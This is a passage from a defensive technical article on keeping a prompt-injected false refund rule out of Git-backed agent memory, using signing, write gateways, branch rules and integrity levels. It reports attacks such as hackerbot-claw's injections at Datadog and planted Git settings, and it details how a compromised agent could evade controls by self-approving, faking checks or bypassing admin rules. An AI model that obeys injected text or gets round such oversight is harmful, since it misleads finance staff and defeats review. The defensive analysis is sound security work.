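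A signature covers the files only through their hashes, so its security depends on the hash function. Git still uses SHA-1 by default, although researchers published ways to construct collisions, meaning two different inputs with the same hash, in 2017 and 2020. In *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, Chacon (2026) explains how an attacker could prepare a harmless file and a malicious file with the same hash, wait until someone signs a commit containing the harmless one, and then swap them without invalidating the signature. He estimates that a collision costs a few tens of thousands of dollars. He regards the attack as theoretical and argues that replacing SHA-1 everywhere will cost far more than it is worth.

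Git is moving from SHA-1 to SHA-256 anyway. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Git has been able to manage SHA-256 repositories since 2020, but wider use also required a way to move commits between repositories with different hash functions. Git's list of planned changes includes making SHA-256 the default for new repositories in version 3.0. GitLab reported in September 2026 that Git's developers had scheduled that version for spring 2027. At the time of that report, GitLab had supported SHA-256 for a year, and GitHub had announced a private beta and expected general availability within a few months.

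Converting an existing store to SHA-256 makes old signatures harder to check. Git's *fast-(import|export): improve on commit signature output format*, a change to its import and export tools, labels each signature as applying to either the SHA-1 or the SHA-256 form of the commit. A company that converts its store would therefore need the SHA-1 form to check signatures made before the conversion, which is a reason to start a new store on SHA-256 where the forge supports it. Using SHA-256 would not have kept out the refund rule, because the outsider got it into the store through a support ticket and didn't need a hash collision.

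### The refund rule with a valid signature

Suppose each of the five agents now has its own key, held by a signing service, and the forge rejects unsigned commits. The outsider submits the same ticket. The support agent saves the false rule, the service signs the commit, and the forge accepts it. The finance agent pulls the commit, confirms that the signature is valid and that the signer matches the author, and pays the refund.

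Every check gave the correct result. According to Morrison, a valid signature establishes only that the holder of the key asserted this content when signing. It doesn't establish that the holder wrote or reviewed the content, or that an agent acting for somebody stayed within its authority. Signing could even make this attack more effective. If the finance agent were instructed to trust signed entries, it would give the signed false rule more weight than an anonymous note.

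Signing does limit what an attacker can do with stolen credentials. Someone with the sales agent's push credential but no access to its signing key can no longer add entries. Someone with both can add entries only under the sales agent's name, provided the company checks that the signer and author match. When the company discovers the false refund, the signature identifies the support agent as the signer and rules out the other four. The company can also list everything else the support agent signed, but it needs a record of sources to tell which of those entries came from the same ticket.

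Revocation is a poor fit here because nobody stole the support agent's key. Revoking it would stop an honest agent, and the agent would sign its next false claim with the replacement key.

### GAM and cogmem

GAM (Git-Native Agent Memory) is a small open-source tool that stores each memory as a Markdown file in a Git repository. The introduction to Substr8 Labs' *GAM* says that "Every change is signed" and that each memory's commit hash is cryptographic proof of its content. The hash does prove the content but not who wrote it, so proof of authorship depends on every change being signed.

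The developer's own package page contradicts that first claim. Substr8, a command-line program that includes GAM, lists a signing requirement for each path:

| Path | Signature required |
|---|---|
| `SOUL.md`, `AGENTS.md` | A human's OpenPGP key |
| `MEMORY.md` | The agent's identity |
| `memory/daily/*` | None |
| `memory/archive/*` | Not applicable (read-only) |

Support for cryptographic signing is also optional at installation. Anyone who can write to the daily notes can therefore leave an unsigned false statement there. If an agent later condenses those notes into `MEMORY.md`, it signs the statement as its own. Requiring a human signature on `SOUL.md` and `AGENTS.md` is stronger, because an agent without the human's key can't provide one. But that protects only those two files. A vendor's refund rule would more naturally go in the folder for people, organisations and projects, for which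 the table lists no requirement.

Each GAM memory also has fields for its source and the writer's confidence. For the false rule, the support agent could enter "conversation" and "high". Both values would be plausible, and a signature would protect them from later changes without verifying either one.

WritersLogic makes a broader claim for *cogmem*, its signed memory for coding agents. It says that because every memory is signed, the software can detect and reject a "poisoned or altered memory" before it influences the agent. This is reasonable for altered memories. In the MemoryTrap demonstration, a malicious package overwrote memory files directly, and a signature check would have exposed the change unless the package could obtain a valid signature. That is hard to prevent when the key is on the same machine and the package runs with the user's permissions. The claim fails for poison that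 the agent writes itself, because the agent's signature on the false refund rule is valid.

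## Withholding write credentials and protecting the main branch

The signed refund rule reached `main` because the support agent could push there. An agent without a write credential can't change the store, whatever it has read. It instead proposes entries to a separate process, the write gateway, which holds the credential and applies only the proposals that pass its checks. Security engineers call this privilege separation, where the part of the system exposed to hostile text gets the fewest rights.

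### How GitHub Agentic Workflows divides the work

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents inside GitHub Actions, the forge's service for automated jobs. By default, everything in an Actions job shares the same access. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, an agent with shell access that follows a prompt injection could therefore search configuration files, SSH keys and logs for credentials. The designers assume that the agent will misbehave and keep those secrets away from it. A proposed change goes through five steps:

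1. A person writes a configuration that lists which kinds of change the agent may request, and how many. A compiler turns it into an Actions workflow.
2. The agent runs in its own container with a token that can only read. It edits and commits files in a local copy, then calls a tool such as `create_pull_request`.
3. A gateway server in another container checks the structure of the request and appends it to a file.
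4. When the agent exits, the workflow stores the requests and the agent's commits for the next job. A separate agent run, using the same AI engine with security instructions, first searches them for threats.
5. A separate job with write permission checks the proposal, applies the commits to a new branch and opens a pull request.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, gives the central requirement in formal terms:

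$$\forall w \in \text{Workflows}:\ \text{permissions}(w.\text{agent}) \cap \{\text{issues:write},\ \text{pull-requests:write},\ \text{contents:write},\ \ldots\} = \varnothing$$

The agent has no write permissions in any workflow. For a shared memory, the most important one to withhold is `contents:write`, because it allows pushes. The agent must also never be able to reach the credentials of the job that writes while the agent is running, whether through an environment variable, a leaked file or any other route.

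A script can check the first requirement by reading the compiled workflow file, without running the model, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection. The second requirement needs a manual audit, because credentials can leak in many ways.

The specification describes how the token could leak when a process that holds it runs Git in a folder the agent can write to. Git reads settings from that folder, and some of them name programs for Git to run, so a compromised agent could plant a setting that makes Git run the agent's own command with the token. GitHub therefore uses only a harmless read command while searching for the right folder, and checks the target repository against the allowed list before it writes. A company that builds its own gateway could apply patches in a fresh clone that no agent can access.

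### What the gateway checks

The writing job runs its checks in a fixed order. It validates the structure of each request, counts the requests, and removes risky patterns from the text. If configured to, it also removes links to unapproved sites and rejects changes to unapproved repositories. It then resolves references to other items before writing anything.

According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the default limits are one pull request per run, 100 files per pull request and 1,024 kilobytes per patch. If an agent asks for too many pull requests, the job rejects all of them, not only the excess. This prevents a flood of pull requests, but an attacker could get an honest session's proposals discarded by making the agent ask for one too many.

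Limiting pull requests does little to limit entries. Each of the company's agents normally runs four sessions a day and proposes ten entries per session. At the default limits, a compromised agent could change 100 files per session, or 400 a day. Lowering the file limit to 15 would reduce the daily total to 60 files, or 60 entries if each file holds one. An outsider who can start extra sessions, such as by opening more tickets, gets the full allowance in each session.

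The false refund rule needs only one file and is well-formed text with no link or secret, so the gateway opens the pull request. The specification lists this as a residual risk, since an agent may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within the limits. It recommends monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review. With the gateway, however, the rule is only a proposal, and the finance agent won't read it unless it is merged into `main`.

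This protection has costs:

- Agents see each other's entries only after a merge.
- The writing job creates new commits, so the agents' own signatures are lost and the gateway has to record which agent and run made each proposal.
- When two agents change the same lines, somebody has to resolve the conflict.
- Pull requests created this way don't start automated tests by default, so a company that relies on such tests has to configure a trigger.

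### The rules on the main branch

Anyone who compromises the repository can rewrite the workflow and remove its limits. As a defense, the specification recommends branch protection, review and signing. Branch rules also restrict credentials outside the gateway, such as an old token that still has write permission. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the rules, which require a paid plan for private repositories. To see what each rule adds, suppose a compromised agent has ordinary write permission.

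If the agent can push directly to `main`, it can add the refund rule with one command, as in the original attack. Requiring a pull request prevents that. But GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* notes that a pull request doesn't necessarily need approval, so the agent could open one and merge it immediately.

GitHub blocks force pushes to protected branches and deletion of those branches by default. A force push can replace a branch's history instead of adding to it. Without this protection, the agent could move `main` back to a commit made before the finance team wrote the correct refund rule. GitHub doesn't let anyone delete a repository's default branch, but if the company kept its trusted memory on another, unprotected branch, the agent could delete that one.

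**Required approvals** stop the agent from merging an entry that nobody else has approved. The agent could still get a harmless note approved, push the refund rule to the same branch, and merge both. One setting prevents this by cancelling approvals when the proposed changes differ from what the reviewer saw. Another requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. GitHub considers cancelling approvals safer against this trick, but it creates more work because merging a related pull request can also cancel an approval.

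The company also needs to restrict who can dismiss a reviewer's objection. Otherwise, if the reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss it, including the compromised agent.

A required automated check might test whether an entry has the right format. Any account with write permission can report the result of a check, so the agent could report a pass for a check that never ran. The company can prevent this by accepting results only from one named application.

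The required signatures rule stops someone with the agent's push credential but no signing key from adding unsigned commits under any author's name. It still accepts commits marked "Partially verified", so the company also needs its own check that the signer matches the author.

### Path owners

Approval helps most when the reviewer knows the subject. A sales manager may not know whether a vendor's refunds need a second signature. GitHub's *About code owners* explains how a file named `CODEOWNERS` assigns people or teams to paths. If the branch requires owner review, a change to an owned path can't merge until an owner approves it. The company's file might look like this:

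```
*             @example/memory-reviewers
/vendors/     @example/finance-leads
/AGENTS.md    @example/platform-admins
/skills/      @example/platform-admins
/.github/     @example/platform-admins
```

GitHub applies the last line that matches a path, so moving the first line to the bottom would assign every path to the general reviewers. GitHub reads `CODEOWNERS` from the pull request's target branch. Editing the file in a pull request therefore doesn't change who reviews that pull request, but if the edit merges, it can change the owners for later ones. The final line guards against this by assigning an owner to the folder that contains `CODEOWNERS`.

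Mistakes in the file can remove protection. GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist or lacks write access. A typo in the second line could leave the vendor files with the general reviewers or with no owner.

When a line in the CODEOWNERS file names several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. Companies that want two approvals from the finance team can use a ruleset, GitHub's newer form of branch rule, which can require a set number of approvals from a particular team for particular paths.

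Path owners may also never hear about a proposal. GitHub Agentic Workflows opens pull requests as drafts by default, and GitHub doesn't automatically ask owners to review drafts. The company would have to turn off the draft setting or have someone mark each proposal as ready for review.

### Why instruction files need stricter rules

An instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, contains standing instructions for a coding agent. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts that the agent can run. Both can be stored as text beside ordinary notes, but a hostile change to either can do more damage than a hostile change to a note.

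Agents usually load instruction files at the start of a session, so an attacker doesn't need a later question to match the planted text. Automatic loading was probably one reason planted text, once saved, steered HERMES more often than OpenClaw.

An instruction also affects more tasks than a factual note does. A false note about one vendor matters only when a task involves that vendor, but an order to skip confirmation for small payments can affect all of them. A hostile script in a skill can run with whatever permissions the agent has. People should rarely need to change instruction or skill files, so a stricter approval rule for them would add little work.

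By default, GitHub refuses agent patches that change instruction files, `CODEOWNERS`, lists of software dependencies, or any top-level folder whose name starts with a dot. It also protects `README.md` and similar documents because agents often load them as context. The workflow's author can instead allow such changes or send them to a person as an issue.

According to the specification, excluding `AGENTS.md` removes this protection from every file with that name, while excluding `/AGENTS.md` removes it only from the one in the top folder.

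The default list suits code repositories better than shared memory. It omits `MEMORY.md` and ordinary `skills/` folders, and Letta loads top-level memory files into the system prompt regardless of their names. A list of allowed paths is safer because the gateway refuses changes to any path that isn't on it. The support agent's list could contain only `support/` and `customers/`.

Path rules can't detect an instruction stored in a folder meant for facts. The false refund rule looks like a fact about a vendor, but the finance agent treats it as permission to pay. The company should therefore keep any entry that authorises an action, such as a payment rule or spending limit, in a path that finance owns.

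### What branch rules stopped at Datadog

In February and March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent, attacked public repositories on GitHub. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes the attack on their company, Datadog. One of Datadog's automated workflows copied the names of changed files into a shell script. The attacker opened a pull request with a command hidden in a filename, and the workflow ran the command.

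That workflow's token could write to the repository. The attacker used it to push a new branch containing a harmless commit. Hamsen and colleagues checked the audit logs and concluded that the attacker could not have changed `main`, because Datadog required pull requests for default branches across the organisation. A separate setting prevented automated workflows from creating or approving pull requests.

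This is Datadog's own account and it does not report an attempt to push to `main`, but it shows how branch rules limit what an attacker can do in practice with a stolen write credential. Other targets fared worse. StepSecurity, a security company that investigated the campaign, lists the repository of the security scanner Trivy as fully compromised.

The same attacker also tried to change a policy file through prompt injection. It opened an issue in another Datadog repository, where an agent running on Claude sorts incoming reports. The issue contained instructions to add a line to `CODEOWNERS` that would make a new name the owner of every file. The agent recognised the attack and ignored it. The line would have had no effect anyway, because the name didn't belong to a valid user. Hamsen and colleagues also say the workflow could not have put code into the repository.

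The agent's refusal is the least reliable of these protections. Hamsen and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, in which an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of a successful injection.

### Settings that undo the rules

A forge can't always detect when an agent approves its own proposal. If the gateway opens the pull request and pushes the commits, the forge records the gateway's account for both. The support agent could then approve an entry it wrote if its account has write permission. An attacker who controls two agents could also use one to approve the other's proposal.

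Agents with read-only accounts can't provide required approvals, because GitHub counts those only from reviewers with write permission. The gateway must not restore that ability by submitting approvals for them. GitHub Agentic Workflows can submit reviews for an agent, and GitHub recommends limiting those reviews to comments by default.

By default, branch protection rules also don't apply to administrators or to custom roles with permission to bypass the rules. An agent running with an administrator's token could therefore push directly to `main`. The company can extend the rules to administrators, but an administrator can still switch them off. Rulesets have a list of roles, teams and applications that may bypass them, and the gateway should not be on that list.

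The rules also fail if an agent can edit the files that define them. If the memory repository contains the gateway's configuration, a merged proposal could raise the limits for later proposals. Owner approval protects the files on `main`, but a changed workflow may run from another branch before it is merged. Hamsen and colleagues recommend making secrets available only to protected branches, so a contributor can't obtain them by modifying a workflow.

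A push ruleset goes further and blocks changes to chosen paths on every branch. It may be simpler to keep the gateway's configuration in a separate repository that no agent or gateway can write to. GitHub Agentic Workflows supports this arrangement by letting a workflow in one repository propose changes to another repository named in its configuration.

### A minimal rule set for the five agents

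The company could start with these rules:

| Applies to | Rule | What a compromised agent could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accounts | Read permission only | Push, merge or approve entries |
| Gateway | One pull request and 15 files per session | Flood the store with entries |
| Gateway | A list of allowed folders for each agent | Propose another department's rules |
| Gateway configuration | A separate repository with no agent or gateway access | Loosen the checks |
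| `main` | A pull request with one human approval, which new changes cancel | Merge an unread entry, or add one after approval |
| `main` | No force push or deletion | Remove correct entries |
| `main` | Owner approval for vendor rules, instruction files, skills and `.github/` | Get a payment rule past a reviewer who can't judge it |
| `main` | Signed commits | Add unsigned entries under another name with a stolen push credential |
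| `main` | No bypass, including for administrators | Use an administrator's token to skip review |

The UK Health Security Agency's standard *Branch protection rules* requires several of the same protections, including a pull request, at least one approval, cancellation of outdated approvals, and a ban on force pushes and deletions. It recommends signed commits and leaves owner review optional. For shared memory, owner review should be mandatory for payment rules, which no automated test can verify.

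Suppose the outsider's ticket arrives again with these rules in place. The support agent writes the false rule to `vendors/refunds.md` in its local copy and submits a proposal. The gateway rejects it because `vendors/` isn't on the support agent's list. If the agent instead saves the same rule under `support/`, the proposal passes every automated check and waits for a general reviewer. If the reviewer approves it, the finance agent can find the false rule in a search the next time a refund request arrives.

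## Separating branches by agent and by trust

Even with a write gateway and a protected `main`, one careless approval exposes all five agents to the false refund rule, and useful entries have to wait for a merge. Separate branches ease both problems because agents can save entries immediately, while the company limits which other agents read them.

### Three ways to divide the store

*Repo Memory*, a feature of GitHub Agentic Workflows, comes close to giving each agent its own branch. Each memory has an ID and a separate branch, such as `memory/support`. The workflow copies the branch's files into a folder for the agent. After the run, it commits any changes and pushes them if threat detection finds nothing. By default, it accepts up to 100 files of 100 KB each and 10 KB of changes per push. A rule such as "Refunds for this vendor need no approval" takes about 40 bytes, so one push can add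 well over a hundred of them. If two runs use the same memory at once, the later push overwrites the earlier one wherever they conflict, so a false entry can replace a correct one that the other run has just saved.

A bad write can affect any agent that reads the branch. If only the support agent reads `memory/support`, the false rule can mislead only that agent's later sessions. If all five agents read all five branches, the rule reaches as many agents as it did on `main`. Even then, separate branches would stop someone with the support agent's credentials from altering the 160 entries that the other agents write each day, provided each credential can write to only one branch.

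Branches alone don't restrict what an agent can read, because GitHub grants read access to a whole repository. To keep the finance agent from reading the support branch, the company needs separate repositories or a trusted program that fetches only the permitted branches and copies their contents to the agent as plain files.

A branch per task confines a bad write more tightly. The false rule affects the rest of that task and disappears if the company discards the branch. But later tasks can benefit from the memory on that branch only if the company merges some of it. Tasks that run in worktrees of one repository also share its refs, so an agent that can run Git commands in one worktree can move another task's branch.

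The repository can have one branch per integrity level, which is a rank for how far the company trusts content, or an agent run, not to be corrupted. Agents at the same level can share entries immediately, and agents at higher levels don't receive them.

| One branch for each | Who reads it | How far one bad write reaches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | That agent, or every agent if the company allows it | That agent's later sessions, or everyone | Little sharing, or five branches to search |
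| Task | Agents working on that task | The rest of the task, until a merge | Lessons disappear without a merge |
| Integrity level | Runs at that level or lower | All of those runs | Somebody has to assign every run the right level |

### Biba's two rules

The rules for separating levels come from Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. He set them out in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, a report first issued in 1975. If $i(s)$ is the integrity level of a program or person $s$, and $i(o)$ is the level of a file $o$, his strict policy requires:

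$$s \text{ reads } o \Rightarrow i(o) \ge i(s) \qquad\qquad s \text{ writes } o \Rightarrow i(s) \ge i(o)$$

In other words, a run may not read from a lower level or write to a higher one. If every read and write obeys both rules, content can stay at its level or move down, but never up. This applies to reworded content too, so even though the support agent's wording hid that the entry came from a customer, under Biba's rules the entry can't rise above the level of the run that wrote it.

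The rules would stop the finance agent from doing its job if applied strictly, because refund requests come from outsiders. Biba also described a "low-water-mark" policy, in which reading something less trusted lowers the reader's level. A finance run could then read the request but would lose the right to write trusted entries. Alternatively, an ordinary program could extract the vendor number and the amount from each request, so that the finance agent never reads the outsider's free text.

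GitHub's Safe Outputs specification applies the same restrictions to agent memory but calls a breach a "Bell-LaPadula write-up violation". David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model, from the early 1970s, protects secrecy by forbidding reading up, so that a clerk can't open a secret file, and writing down, so that a general can't copy secrets into a public one. It allows writing up, so a developer who followed that model instead of the specification's text would let the least trusted runs write to the most trusted memory.

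In *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by GitHub's research group GitHub Next, each agent and each piece of data carries separate sets of tags for integrity and secrecy. An agent may read data only if the data has all the integrity tags the agent requires, and may write only to destinations with no integrity tags that the agent lacks. The secrecy rules are the reverse. An agent may read only data with no secrecy tags that the agent lacks, and may write only to destinations that have all of the agent's secrecy tags.

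### How GitHub's cache memory uses the levels

Cache memory is a feature of GitHub Agentic Workflows that keeps an agent's files between runs in the temporary storage of GitHub Actions. In March 2026, GitHub added rules to the specification that turn the saved folder into a small Git repository with one branch per level. The same level names also apply to the GitHub content an agent reads, though the tests differ:

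| Level | Memory, in the specification | Content an agent reads, according to GitHub Next |
|---|---|---|
| `merged` | Passed review and reached the default branch | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| `approved` | From pull requests that reviewers approved | From owners, members and collaborators, plus everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | From open pull requests without approval | From contributors, including first-time ones |
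| `none` | From workflows with no policy on what they may read | From anonymous users and new users with no history |

A run's level is the minimum that its policy sets for the content it reads. A run that accepts only `approved` content or better therefore writes to the `approved` branch. Each run goes through five steps:

1. The workflow restores a saved copy of the folder. It searches by a key such as `memory-unapproved-7e4d9f12-support-12345678`, which contains the level, a hash of the policy, the workflow and the run number.
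2. It checks out the branch for the run's level.
3. It merges every higher branch into that one, starting with the highest. If a merge fails, the run stops.
4. The agent reads and writes ordinary files and doesn't need to know about Git.
5. The workflow commits all changes to the run's own branch and saves the folder, even if the agent failed. The commit message gives the run number, so an investigator can match each change to a run.

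The policy hash covers the minimum level, the blocked users and the repositories the agent may read. Changing any of these changes the key. This is meant to keep a run under a strict policy from inheriting files that an earlier run saved under a loose one.

### The refund rule at `unapproved`

Suppose the company applies these branch rules to its shared store. The support and sales agents run at `unapproved`, finance at `approved` and purchasing at `merged`. Nobody has set a policy for the operations agent, so it runs at `none`. The support agent reads the outsider's ticket and saves the false rule, and the workflow commits it to the `unapproved` branch.

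| Agent | Level | Higher branches merged in | New entries available per day | Receives the false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | `merged` | None | 40 | No |
| Finance | `approved` | `merged` | 80 | No |
| Support, sales | `unapproved` | `merged`, `approved` | 160 | Yes |
| Operations | `none` | All three | 200 | Yes |

The finance agent doesn't receive the false rule, so it asks for the usual approval for the next refund. This works even if nobody has recognised the entry as false. The other three agents do receive the rule, and the sales agent might repeat it to a customer, so the method protects only the agents that the company has placed at a higher level. If the sales agent saves its own version of the rule, that copy also stays on `unapproved`.

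Under the specification, higher-level content should win when two versions conflict, so merges use Git's `-X theirs` option, which settles conflicts in favour of the incoming branch. But a merge combines only the changes made on each branch since their last common commit. Suppose the support run merges in the correct rule from `merged` and then overwrites that rule with the false one. If `merged` has no new commits when the next `unapproved` run starts, Git reports that everything is up to date and leaves the false rule in place.

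The merge order can also cause Git to keep the wrong version. A run at `none` merges `merged` first and `unapproved` last, and in a conflict this option keeps the version from the last branch merged. The operations agent would get the false rule even though `merged` contains the correct one. The specification covers neither outcome, but both follow from how Git merges.

These problems affect only runs at `unapproved` and `none`, so the false rule still doesn't reach finance. The company could avoid the problems by giving the agent a separate read-only folder for each higher level instead of mixing the files. The agent could then also tell a reviewed rule from another agent's note.

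### The fallback key and the import of old files

The specification's version 1.29.8, dated 1 October 2026, still contains two rules that let untrusted files reach a trusted run. Under the first, if no saved copy has a key that matches the run's level and policy, the workflow accepts any copy whose key begins with `memory-`. Keys at every level begin that way. GitHub keeps this fallback so that workflows can bring over caches from the old format, and requires its removal in a future major version.

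A run would reach the fallback the first time it starts at a given level, or after its saved copies expire. GitHub's *Cache Memory* gives a default lifetime of seven days. A policy change would also trigger the fallback, because the new hash doesn't match the old copy. The bare prefix still matches it, so the workflow could restore the files the hash was supposed to exclude. The specification doesn't mention this.

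If the restored copy already has the four branches, much of the protection remains. A run at `merged` checks out the `merged` branch, and the false rule stays on `unapproved`, unless someone has tampered with the repository.

The second rule makes old copies more dangerous. They contain plain files with no branches, so the workflow commits every file to `merged` and creates the other branches from that commit. A false rule that any agent saved before the upgrade would become `merged` content and reach runs at all four levels.

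The specification also says that old keys will never match the new search. That contradicts the fallback, since an old key such as `memory-my-workflow-12345678` begins with `memory-`. Caches last seven days, so the risk is greatest just after an upgrade. A company can avoid it by deleting old caches before upgrading. Importing the files into `none` would also be safer than importing into `merged`, because nobody knows which files came from trusted runs.

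Two further weaknesses follow from the key format, although the specification draws neither conclusion:

- **Trusted accounts don't affect the hash.** A policy can name extra trusted users and bots, but the rules for computing the hash leave those fields empty. Adding a trusted user changes what the agent reads without changing the key, so the run keeps its old files.
- **Separate keys may prevent the merging.** A run at `none` normally restores a copy that an earlier `none` run of the same workflow saved. Runs at other levels save their work in other copies. The higher branches in the `none` copy would therefore stay as they were when that copy began, and merging them would bring in nothing new.

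The second weakness would make the separation stronger than GitHub intended but remove most of the sharing. A company could check for this by saving a harmless note in an `approved` run and looking for it in a later `none` run. It should also check which keys its compiled workflows use. As of April 2026, the *Cache Memory* page still described the older design, which had no version control and used a series of ever-shorter fallback keys.

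### Why copying `.git` differs from cloning

Git keeps a repository's objects, refs and local settings in a folder named `.git`. A clone copies the objects and refs but creates new settings on the receiving machine. Cache memory saves the whole folder, so the next run also gets the previous run's settings. As with the write gateway, an attacker could therefore plant a setting that makes Git run the attacker's program, and it could take effect in the next session.

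GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) reports this weakness in DeepSeek-Reasonix Studio, a desktop program for working with coding agents. An attacker's settings could run code when a developer viewed a file's changes. The program already blocked several dangerous settings, but not one that Git selects separately for each file. A fixed version is available. GitLab found the same kind of flaw in several other widely used agents, and advises developers to override every relevant setting every time they call Git or avoid the Git features that use those settings.

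Manifold Security reported a similar problem, in which a repository could replace a helper program with a malicious one. According to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, the agent ran the malicious program before any authentication or safety checks. Goose, Claude Code and Cursor had released patches by the time Manifold published, but OpenAI Codex, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build were still vulnerable, and a second method still worked against Claude Code.

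GitLab notes that cloning a repository over HTTPS or SSH doesn't transfer the local settings, so repositories GitLab hosts don't spread its version of the flaw. A cached `.git` folder lacks this protection. Cache memory checks the agent's files, such as for permitted types and sizes, but GitHub requires those checks to skip `.git` because its contents would fail them. The workflow then runs Git in the restored folder before the next agent starts.

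The specification acknowledges that a compromised runner, the machine that executes the workflow, could alter `.git` in the saved copy, and it recommends restricting access to runners. But the agent also works in the folder that contains `.git`. The specification's twelve requirements for cache memory don't include making `.git` read-only or having the workflow discard the settings stored there. Unless an implementation adds such a protection, the integrity branches depend on the agent not altering `.git`, because a compromised agent with shell access might be able to change the settings or move the `merged` branch.

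The company can avoid this by storing the branches on a forge and making a fresh clone for each run. If it has to move them as a file, it can use a Git bundle, which holds objects and refs but no local settings. After the run, a trusted program should copy only the agent's ordinary files into a clean clone and commit them there.

A freshly cloned repository can contain files that an agent's software treats as commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a flaw that Manifold's Francisco Rosales found in Cursor's command-line agent. A cloned repository could run any command before the user had decided whether to trust it, and could do so outside the sandbox even when the sandbox was switched on. The flaw was in a feature that puts the agent in an isolated worktree, which keeps tasks from overwriting each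 other's files but doesn't limit what a command can do to the machine. Within three days, Cursor stopped repositories from running commands before the user's trust decision, but it closed the report as having no security impact.

### Filtering what an agent reads

The integrity branches control which saved entries an agent receives, but not what else it reads during a run. If the finance agent reads the outsider's ticket directly, it can save the false rule to `approved`. GitHub therefore combines the branches with integrity filtering, which removes content below the run's minimum integrity level before the agent receives it.

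GitHub Next divides the work between two components. A GitHub-specific guard labels each item by its author and any approval it has received. A small program called a reference monitor then compares the labels with the agent's minimum and removes items that fall below it. Because neither component evaluates the wording, this approach has an advantage against politely worded malicious text, which most of the prompt-injection filters in earlier tests missed.

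The author's relationship to the repository sets an item's starting level. Maintainers, the people who run the repository, can adjust it:

- They can list trusted users and bots, whose content counts as `approved`.
- They can raise a single issue or pull request to `approved` with a chosen label, or a single comment with an emoji such as a thumbs-up.
- They can lower an item with a thumbs-down, which overrides any thumbs-up.
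- They can block a user completely, which overrides everything else.

These adjustments are convenient, but a thumbs-up also lets an agent read text it would otherwise never see. People use the same emoji to agree with a comment or thank its author, so the company should choose one that its staff don't use casually. It should also check whether a maintainer's approval still applies after someone edits the comment, because GitHub Next doesn't explain this.

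GitHub Next admits that the filter relies on maintainers' accounts being secure. If an attacker takes over one and posts malicious comments, the filter still labels them `approved`. GitHub Next argues that the network firewall, the sandbox and the limits on what an agent may write would contain the damage. Those controls work better against attempts to steal data or damage the repository than against the false refund rule, which is ordinary text the agent is allowed to save. With one stolen account, the attacker could bypass the support agent and send the rule directly to finance.

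Outsiders can also get their text labeled `approved` without stealing an account, because everything in a private repository counts as `approved`. If the company's help desk copies customer tickets into a private repository as issues, a claim in an outsider's ticket gets the same label as a message from the head of finance. The company should keep such tickets out of reach of any agent that runs at `approved`.

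The filter covers only GitHub's tool server for agents and its command-line program. Support for other systems, such as Jira and Slack, is still planned. A run with a minimum of `approved` could therefore read an unfiltered email and save what it learned on the `approved` branch. To prevent this, the company should assign each agent the level of the least trusted source it reads. The support agent answers strangers, so it should run at `none`. The false rule would then reach only the support and operations agents.

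### How a useful lesson moves up

The specification's merges carry content only towards lower trust, which keeps the false rule away from finance but also keeps out everything else that the support and sales agents learn. If the support agent correctly notes that a vendor has changed its billing address, the finance agent won't receive that fact, even though it needs it. In the company's setup, 120 of the 200 daily entries never reach finance and 160 never reach purchasing.

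Merging the whole `unapproved` branch upwards would bring in the false rule along with the billing address. The company instead needs promotion, which moves an entry from a less trusted branch to a more trusted one. The write gateway can do this by copying the approved text into a new commit on the higher branch. Agents at that level and below then receive it on their next run.

Promotion is a deliberate exception to Biba's rules, since whoever chooses which entries to promote has to read from a lower level and write to a higher one. If the company has an agent choose, planted text could influence the agent that is supposed to stop it. A human reviewer won't follow a hidden command but may still believe a plausible false rule.

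## The review queue: who may merge, and what reviewers catch

Promotion gives an entry more readers and more trust, so each proposed memory change first waits in the review queue to be checked. The supervisor, the person or program allowed to merge proposals into the trusted branch, makes the final decision.

### From proposal to merge

Suppose the support agent submits two proposals. One correctly records a vendor's new billing address, and the other is the outsider's false refund rule. Each goes through four stages:

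1. An ordinary program runs fixed checks. It tests whether the entry has the required fields, an acceptable length and an allowed path, whether it contains hidden characters, and whether it conflicts with an existing entry.
2. A language model screens the entry for injected commands, leaked secrets and other threats.
3. The supervisor reads the entry, compares the claim with a source, and approves or rejects it.
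4. The write gateway merges exactly the text that the supervisor approved.

The conflict check flags the true address because it contradicts the old one, but passes the false rule if the vendor has no refund rule yet. When two versions conflict, the system should therefore send both to the supervisor instead of automatically rejecting the change.

Git detects merge conflicts by comparing lines, so it can miss entries that contradict each other. If each entry names its subject and attribute, such as a vendor number and "billing address", a program can look up every other entry with the same pair. The program has to repeat the search just before the merge, because two waiting proposals can contradict each other even if neither contradicts anything already on the branch.

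Hidden characters can make the supervisor and the agent see different text. GitHub's Safe Outputs specification requires the gateway to strip four zero-width characters and most control characters. It also requires the gateway to remove comments between `<!--` and `-->`, which are hidden on a rendered page but visible to an agent reading the raw file. These rules cover text fields such as a pull request's title and description. A memory entry is in the patch, so the company needs its own check on the files. Unicode has other invisible characters, so a list of permitted characters is safer than a list of forbidden ones.

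The same specification lists `merge_pull_request` among the operations an agent can request. The company should not enable it for the five agents that write entries. If the company wants a program as supervisor, that program should do nothing else, and should be able to return only "approve", "reject" or "ask a person". Planted text could still change its verdict but could not make it take any other action.

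According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent can receive an identifier for a request, but this confirms only that the gateway recorded the request. The support agent should therefore not save a note that the company has accepted its rule, because a later session could mistake the note for confirmation.

### Checking a fact and checking code

A code reviewer can run the code. If a function returns the wrong total, a test can expose the error however convincing the author's description is. The refund rule has nothing to run. Whether it is true depends on what the finance department decided, and the repository may contain no record of that decision. The right check depends on the kind of entry:

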